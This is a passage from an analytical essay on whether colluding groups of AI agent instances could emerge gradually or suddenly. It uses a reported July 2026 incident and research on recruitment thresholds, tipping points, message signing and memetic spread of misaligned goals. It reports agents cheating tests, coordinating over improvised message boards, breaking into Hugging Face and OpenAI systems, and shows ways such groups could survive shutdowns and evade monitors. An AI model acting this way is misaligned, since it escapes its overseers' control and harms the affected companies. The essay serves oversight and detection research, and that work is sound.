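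There is some evidence that copies behave uniformly. When Anthropic started a group of agents on the same project at the same moment, 18 out of 30 gave their branch of the code the same name. A group of copies might therefore keep a secret better than a group of people would, but reveal it much more suddenly.

A long project also has far more opportunities for a leak. A group that starts 1,000 new instances a week for five years will have had 260,000 members. If members act independently, each one's chance of reporting would have to be about one in 375,000 for there to be an even chance that none ever reports. Both that rate and one several hundred times higher are consistent with the July evidence.

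A report also has to reach someone who will act on it, which the complaints to the Arena's management did not. More capable models will probably be better at recognising wrongdoing and at finding someone to tell. Whether they report it also depends on what they value, since an instance that shares the group's goal would have no reason to.

### Losing coordinators, access or machines

Even a united and silent group needs computers, passwords, storage and usually a few members who know what the others are doing. Spare members protect it against ordinary losses. If a group has ten coordinators, and each independently has a 10% chance of stopping on a given day, the chance of losing all ten that day is one in 10 billion. But by early on 12 July the attack on Hugging Face had lost every main coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, probably because an outside process stopped many agents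 at once.

Spare members don't help when one event removes everybody. If an event that the group can't recover from has a 5% chance of happening each month, the group has less than a 5% chance of lasting five years. If the monthly chance is 1%, the group has a 55% chance of lasting that long.

The agents that remained in July depended on access that others could withdraw. After Hugging Face locked them out, one agent attributed the errors to an overloaded service and decided to wait until it recovered. A smaller failure, a virtual machine reset, could erase an agent's recent work, so agents began to keep backups of their notes on the message board. That protected the notes from a reset but made the agents more dependent on the board.

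A group can also break its own infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents did when their traffic crashed the software server in early July. Anthropic saw a similar failure when it asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that checked for a free slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules. That would probably help, but the group would then depend on the forum too.

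Anderson argues that disruption could make the problem worse over time, because the groups that survive it will tend to be the most persistent. His example is the message board that appeared after OpenAI cleared the first one. This is weak support, since the new board probably came from habits the model had learned in training rather than from a determined group that had survived. Anderson's argument would be stronger if accounts of such groups entered the training data of later models and taught them to form new groups. He expects the July incident to appear in training data but doesn't expect it to have a large effect.

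More capable models could rebuild tools and replace coordinators faster, so temporary losses would matter less. They would still need computers to run on, and for now those belong to people who can switch them off.

### Impostors and false messages

Instances that coordinate through shared files take instructions from text, so anyone who can write to the files can instruct them. After an accidental impersonation, some of the July agents began to sign important messages.

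To sign messages, an agent generates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. It uses the secret key to compute a signature for each message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. This can show that two messages came from the same key holder, but not who the key holder is. As Wijk and colleagues point out, the July agents had no way to verify a handle when an agent first claimed it, so an impostor could have claimed it first.

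In a lasting group, the coordinator also has to leave the secret key where its successor will find it, because the successor can't sign as the coordinator without it. Anyone else who can read the same files could find the key too.

Signatures don't protect a group from a genuine member that lies. To test how well agents handle this, Anthropic had an agent make a series of decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict the others. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

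People can exploit this trust too. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and control of a computer. Some of the agents obeyed people who weren't their owners. An investigator who discovered a rogue group's message board might be able to post a convincing order to stop.

The results with the lying scout suggest that more capable models will be harder to fool. But a group whose members distrust one another more will also be more likely to ignore a member that has noticed something important. Anthropic expects that simply making agents more sceptical, or more trusting, would fix one of these problems and worsen the other. People manage both problems partly by using reputation to decide whose unusual claims to take seriously. An instance that ends within hours has no time to earn a reputation. The group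 would have to keep reputations in its shared record, where an impostor could try to forge them.

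## Would such a group emerge gradually or suddenly?

Quarrels, objectors and shutdowns can stop a harmful group only while people still have time to notice it and act. That time depends on how quickly three changes happen. Groups of instances could become able to finish much longer projects. Previously unconnected instances could form a group. And an existing group, perhaps one a company built for ordinary work, could start pursuing a goal its operators would reject.

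### How fast ability grows

A modest improvement in each instance can let a group finish much longer projects. Suppose instances vote on every step, as in MAKER, and an answer wins once it has three more votes than any other. The table shows how many steps a single instance and a voting group can each take before the chance of having made no errors falls to 50%.

| Each instance's error rate per step | Lone instance | Voting group |
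|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 steps | 45 steps |
| 10% | 7 | 500 |
| 5% | 14 | 4,800 |
| 2% | 34 | 82,000 |
| 1% | 69 | 670,000 |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of a lone instance's run and makes the group's run eight times as long. The group's run length therefore rises steeply as the error rate falls, but without a sudden jump.

The change could still look like a jump to someone who tracks only whether projects succeed. On a project of 100,000 steps, a group with a 5% error rate would succeed about once in two million attempts. At 2% it would succeed 43% of the time, and at 1%, 90%. Anyone who had measured the error rate would have expected the jump.

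New models cause real jumps, like the one in compiler writing between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, because switching models improves every member of a group on the same day. Errors that members share make improvement more gradual, because voting can't remove them. Once they are the main problem, the group improves only as fast as they become rarer.

It is harder to predict how well a new model will do at work that requires cooperation, which voting does not. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups running a small version of Llama 3.1 succeeded at a coordination task 11% of the time, against 53% for a version about nine times larger. But *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that larger models were not reliably better, even within one family, and that most models coordinated too poorly to get beyond the basic goals.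 The paper suggests that later training, reasoning and use of communication also matter. If so, a company that changes how it trains models for teamwork could get a sudden improvement that nobody would have predicted from the model's size. Agents in that benchmark did better when one could start something and another could finish it a little later, which is the kind of cooperation that short-lived instances need most.

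### When recruitment takes off

Epidemiologists describe a disease's spread by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each case infects. For a group of instances, R is the average number of others each member recruits. If R is below 1, each round of recruits is smaller than the last and the group fades. One founding instance then leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) members, counting itself.

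If R is above 1, the group can keep growing until it runs short of instances to recruit. Let z be the share of the population that it eventually reaches. An instance stays out only if no member ever recruits it. In a large population where members recruit at random, the chance of this is e^(−Rz), so

1 − z = e^(−Rz)

| R | Average size of the group that one founder starts | Share of the population a large outbreak reaches |
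|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | none to speak of |
| 0.9 | 10 | none to speak of |
| 1.1 | depends on population size | 18% |
| 1.5 | depends on population size | 58% |
| 2 | depends on population size | 80% |

In the simplest version of this model, z is also the chance that a single founder starts a large outbreak. At R = 1.1, 82% of founders therefore fail to start one, but if ten instances try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%.

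R depends on how many instances each member reaches and how likely each is to join. If 20 instances read each member's messages and 4% join, R is 0.8 and a founder ends up with about five members. Suppose someone then posts a stolen password that works, and the share that joins rises to 10%. R is now 2, and the group can reach most of the population. If each round of recruiting takes an hour, the group has 1,000 members after about ten hours. At R = 1.1, reaching 1,000 members would take about two days.

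An instance that lasts ten minutes may recruit no others while it is running, but the messages it leaves in a shared record can keep bringing in new instances for as long as they stay up. Deleting old messages is therefore an easy way to lower R.

The July message board grew about as fast as this model would allow, and many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face once one had shown that it could read the company's data. But the board's growth is poor evidence about R. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, so part of the growth came from new arrivals. Many agents had also been examining the software server before they found any messages, so they didn't need to be recruited.

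### Critical mass

In the model above, one contact can be enough to recruit an instance. But sometimes an instance goes along only when enough others already do. In that case, a group can look stable until a minority reaches a certain size.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with a game. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five games, and its instructions didn't mention a wider population. Every population still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Populations of 200 took about as long.

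The populations also developed preferences that their members didn't have. Choosing between two letters, agents tested alone picked each about equally often, but groups settled on one more often than the other. The preference came from how agents reacted to earlier matches and mismatches, and in the most closely examined model it appeared by an agent's third game.

The researchers then took populations that had agreed on one letter and added agents that always chose the other. These stubborn agents had only a local effect until they reached a certain share of the population, above which everyone switched. The threshold depended partly on the letter but much more on the model. With Llama 3 it could be as low as 2%, or one agent in a population of 48, while with Llama 2 it could be 67%. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned their letter without any stubborn agents. In a similar experiment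 with people, the threshold was about 25%.

This is good evidence that language models can have tipping points and that these vary enormously between models. It is much weaker evidence about harmful goals, because an agent loses nothing by switching from one letter to another, whereas a harmful goal conflicts with its instructions and usually with its training. The models also date from 2023 and 2024.

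Group size can produce a threshold too. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents an arbitrary choice between two opinions. One agent at a time saw everyone's current opinion and chose again. If m is the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, an agent chose the first with probability close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

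β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At β = 0 they choose at random. In a large population, the split between the two options stays even until β reaches 1. It then settles at about 75 to 25 when β is 1.1, 93 to 7 when β is 1.5 and 98 to 2 when β is 2. Agreement therefore rises steeply but continuously once β passes 1.

The time a group needs to reach complete agreement changes much more abruptly. It grows slowly with group size as long as β, the strength of agents' tendency to follow the majority, is above about half the natural logarithm of that size. Below that threshold, the time grows exponentially, so in practice the group never agrees. Agents also followed the majority less in larger groups, so most models had a critical size beyond which they could not agree in practice. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, while Claude 3.5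 Sonnet still coordinated at 1,000, the largest size tested. Informal human groups reach about 200. Across models, the critical size rose exponentially with scores on a test of general knowledge. An operator who replaced the model behind a team of 500 might therefore see the team suddenly become able to agree.

Following the majority also protects a group. When everyone in De Marzo and colleagues' model agrees and β is 3, an agent that chooses again goes against the majority only about one time in 400. A well-behaved group of strong conformists would therefore bring most deviant members back to the majority's behavior. But if a stubborn minority changed the group's behavior, the same conformity would make it hard to change back.

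### How a group could turn to a harmful goal

Anderson argues that groups of agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members do. His argument, which loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on the indirect risk of takeover from agent swarms, has three parts.

Anderson argues that an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to look for helpers, because it needs more computing power and access than it has. Suppose 1% of instances have an ambitious goal and half of these look for helpers, while only 1% of the rest do. About a third of the instances looking for helpers would then have an ambitious goal. The July agents fit the idea that agents look for other agents when they are stuck, although they were stuck because their tasks were impossible. Anderson expects that, as models improve, the agents that still get stuck will increasingly be those with the most ambitious goals.

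Goals can also drift after a group has formed. If members occasionally pick up new goals, the ambitious goals should spread furthest, because they give their holders a reason to influence others. Anderson considers this part more speculative. Nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread better than modest ones when their holders try equally hard to spread them, or whether ambitious goals could spread to the instances that monitor the group. The July agents kept to the modest goal of passing their tests.

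The last part is selection, meaning that shutdowns tend to leave behind the most persistent groups. Anderson also expects the survivors to be better hidden.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research makes a related argument about fitness-seekers, AIs that mainly want to score well. Most of them may start out without ambitions, but only one instance has to develop an ambitious goal. This could happen by chance, or because someone gives an instance an unusually ambitious task. An instance that has hidden a mistake may then need to hide the cover-up, and so have more and more to lose if people find out. An instance that has always aimed for a high score might also realise that nobody is scoring it, and have to work out what it wants instead. An instance with an ambitious goal has a reason to pass it on through memory files, chat channels or shared code, unlike one that cares only about its present task.

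How often this leads to a large group depends on R. Suppose one instance in 100 million acquires such a goal, and a company runs a million instances a day. An instance would then acquire the goal about every 100 days. If R is below 1, the goal dies out each time. If R is 1.1, about one case in six would grow into a large group, or one every year and a half.

Mallen had described the mechanism a year earlier in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. In his example, an AI dislikes how its developer treats AI systems and occasionally leaves notes about this for later instances, in memory that people can't read. Over time the notes make the concern stronger and more common, until later instances are willing to act against the developer. He thought the spread could be gradual or sudden, and acknowledged that there were no clear examples yet. In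 2026 he gave an example of an accidental trait that spread, a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* doubted that dangerous values would arise this way. Training selects much more strongly than everyday use does and, in the commenter's view, less benignly. If training hasn't produced a desire for power, the notes that instances leave one another probably won't either. The argument is weaker if developers try hard to prevent such values in training but not afterwards. The commenter also predicted from this argument that the first things to spread will be faults that developers have already seen in training. The events of July fit this prediction well. The agents spread cheating and the use of improvised channels, and OpenAI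 found that training had rewarded both.

There are still few experiments on how goals spread between agents. Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas pass from agent to agent and found the risk easy to reduce at present, though he adds that this may be partly because it is hard to imitate the ideas that would arise and spread in a real group. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied transmission through subliminal associations, which would be much harder to catch with a filter for harmful messages because they don't show in the plain meaning of a text.

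Spreading from agent to agent takes time, even if only hours, but Anderson describes a second, faster route to what he calls a "sudden turn." Thousands of instances may work in the same environment, such as a company's main code repository, and something in it could make many of them misbehave. If 10,000 instances read the same file and it affects 5% of them, 500 would start misbehaving at almost the same moment, without recruiting anyone and with no small outbreaks beforehand. Anderson thinks such instances would be less dangerous than conspirators who had been waiting for a signal, but that AI companies underestimate them. He includes Anthropic, although its August 2026 risk report discusses the risk.

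### Signs of a gradual build-up

The events of 2026 look gradual when put in order. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel dates the agents' first messages on OpenAI's software server to 12 May and their first access to the open internet to 26 May. The last break-in, on 19 July, came almost ten weeks after the first messages. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that agents were also using a public wiki as a message board in May.

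*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes the same escalation month by month, and notes that OpenAI's first public account came only at the end of July. People outside the company therefore learned about ten weeks of development all at once. Techdirt says that OpenAI apparently knew about the wiki long before it became public. So a gradual process gives others gradual warning only if somebody is watching it and tells them.

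The escalation is also weak evidence for Anderson's selection argument. The agents' methods became bolder with each message board, but their goal hardly changed. The 19 July agents ran on a more capable model than those that attacked Hugging Face, which could explain the bolder methods without any selection.

The causes are growing steadily, which is another reason to expect gradual emergence. Anthropic expects agents to take on more work in shared codebases and markets, and thinks that conversations between agents could come to outnumber those that involve people. But steady growth can carry a group across a threshold. Suppose 4% of the instances that read a member's messages join, each member reaches 20 instances, and the number it reaches grows by 10% a month. R, the average number of instances each member recruits, starts at 0.8, so the average group has five members. The average rises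 to eight after one month and 31 after two. In the third month R passes 1, and a large outbreak could reach 12% of all instances. Three months later it could reach 52%.

In this example, only the result changes abruptly. But the small groups that fail get larger as R approaches 1, so a developer who counted them would have a few months' notice.

Mallen expects fitness-seekers to misbehave early, which would be another warning. But he also says that training against every fault developers notice may favour models with longer-term aims, as in Christiano's scenario. Visible failures would then become rarer while the danger grew.

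### Cotra's forecast

In a prominent prediction of rapid change, Cotra forecast that agents would probably be able to run a secret operation inside an AI company within about six months. Some readers took this to mean that AI would take over in that time. She explained on 30 August that the six months apply only to what agents will be able to do. She thinks that another jump in their behaviour, as large as the one between early 2026 and July, could make them try hard to run such an operation.

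The rest of her scenario would take longer. The secret group would have to recruit newer models until it controlled how the company developed AI, and armed force would play a part only once governments and armies depended on the same systems. Most of this would be gradual but hidden, and Cotra doubts there will be another warning as clear as July's before it is too late.

Some critics, including Newport, think the alarm over July is mostly misplaced. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money discusses two common objections, that talk of takeover is hype and that the incident shows only negligence. If negligence was the main cause, better security could greatly reduce the risk. But a company that was careless in July could be careless again, and a security lapse can raise R overnight. The blog also reports that Cotra said agents had begun to coordinate earlier than she had imagined, which suggests that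 even specialists had not been tracking a smooth trend.

Patel shares much of her alarm. He doesn't think July was the last warning, but he thinks it may be the last one he personally can understand. He also passes on a correction from an OpenAI researcher known as Roon, who said the machines the agents took over on 19 July were separate from the clusters with access to model weights. Agents without the weights can't copy their model elsewhere, so they were further from operating independently than the phrase "took over part of OpenAI" suggests.

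Cotra's forecast of what agents will be able to do seems easier to defend than a forecast that they will try to do it. Their abilities have followed a fairly steady trend, while their behaviour changed in a single jump between early 2026 and July, and that jump happened in a test where OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. Her six-month forecast runs until the end of February 2027.

### What would tell the two apart

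Records of groups that failed would be the most useful. If recruitment is approaching a threshold, logs of messages between instances should show many small groups whose average size keeps rising. A large group that appeared without smaller ones before it would suggest a shared cause.

Developers can also check transcripts for the order of events within a group. When a behaviour spreads from agent to agent, nearly every member has read another's message before it starts to misbehave. If many members start before reading any messages from the others, something in the environment or in their training has caused each to misbehave separately. The difference matters for the response, because deleting messages works against spread but not against a shared cause.

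To measure spread directly, Mallen suggests changing the usual test of safeguards, in which human attackers control everything the AI does. The attackers would instead control only a small, perhaps random, share of its actions and try to convert the other instances. Researchers could repeat this with increasing shares to find out whether the number of converts rises steadily or jumps at some point, as it did with Ashery and colleagues' letters. To test Anderson's selection argument, they could run the same model throughout, wiping the shared record of some groups and leaving others alone. If the surviving groups' goals became more ambitious, better models couldn't be the reason.

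A group whose values change slowly, through thousands of notes, would be harder to study in advance. Mallen points out that developers can invent a long memory for a test but can't easily recreate the months of choices about what to keep that would produce a real one. Developers would have to examine the instances repeatedly during use.

Whether any of this gives people enough time depends on how fast they hear about it. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its monitors, which read agents' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running them during the tests. A day would have been enough to stop the July agents, which took more than two days to get from their first message to Hugging Face's internal data, but not to stop a group that grew to 1,000 members in ten hours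 and did its damage the same day.
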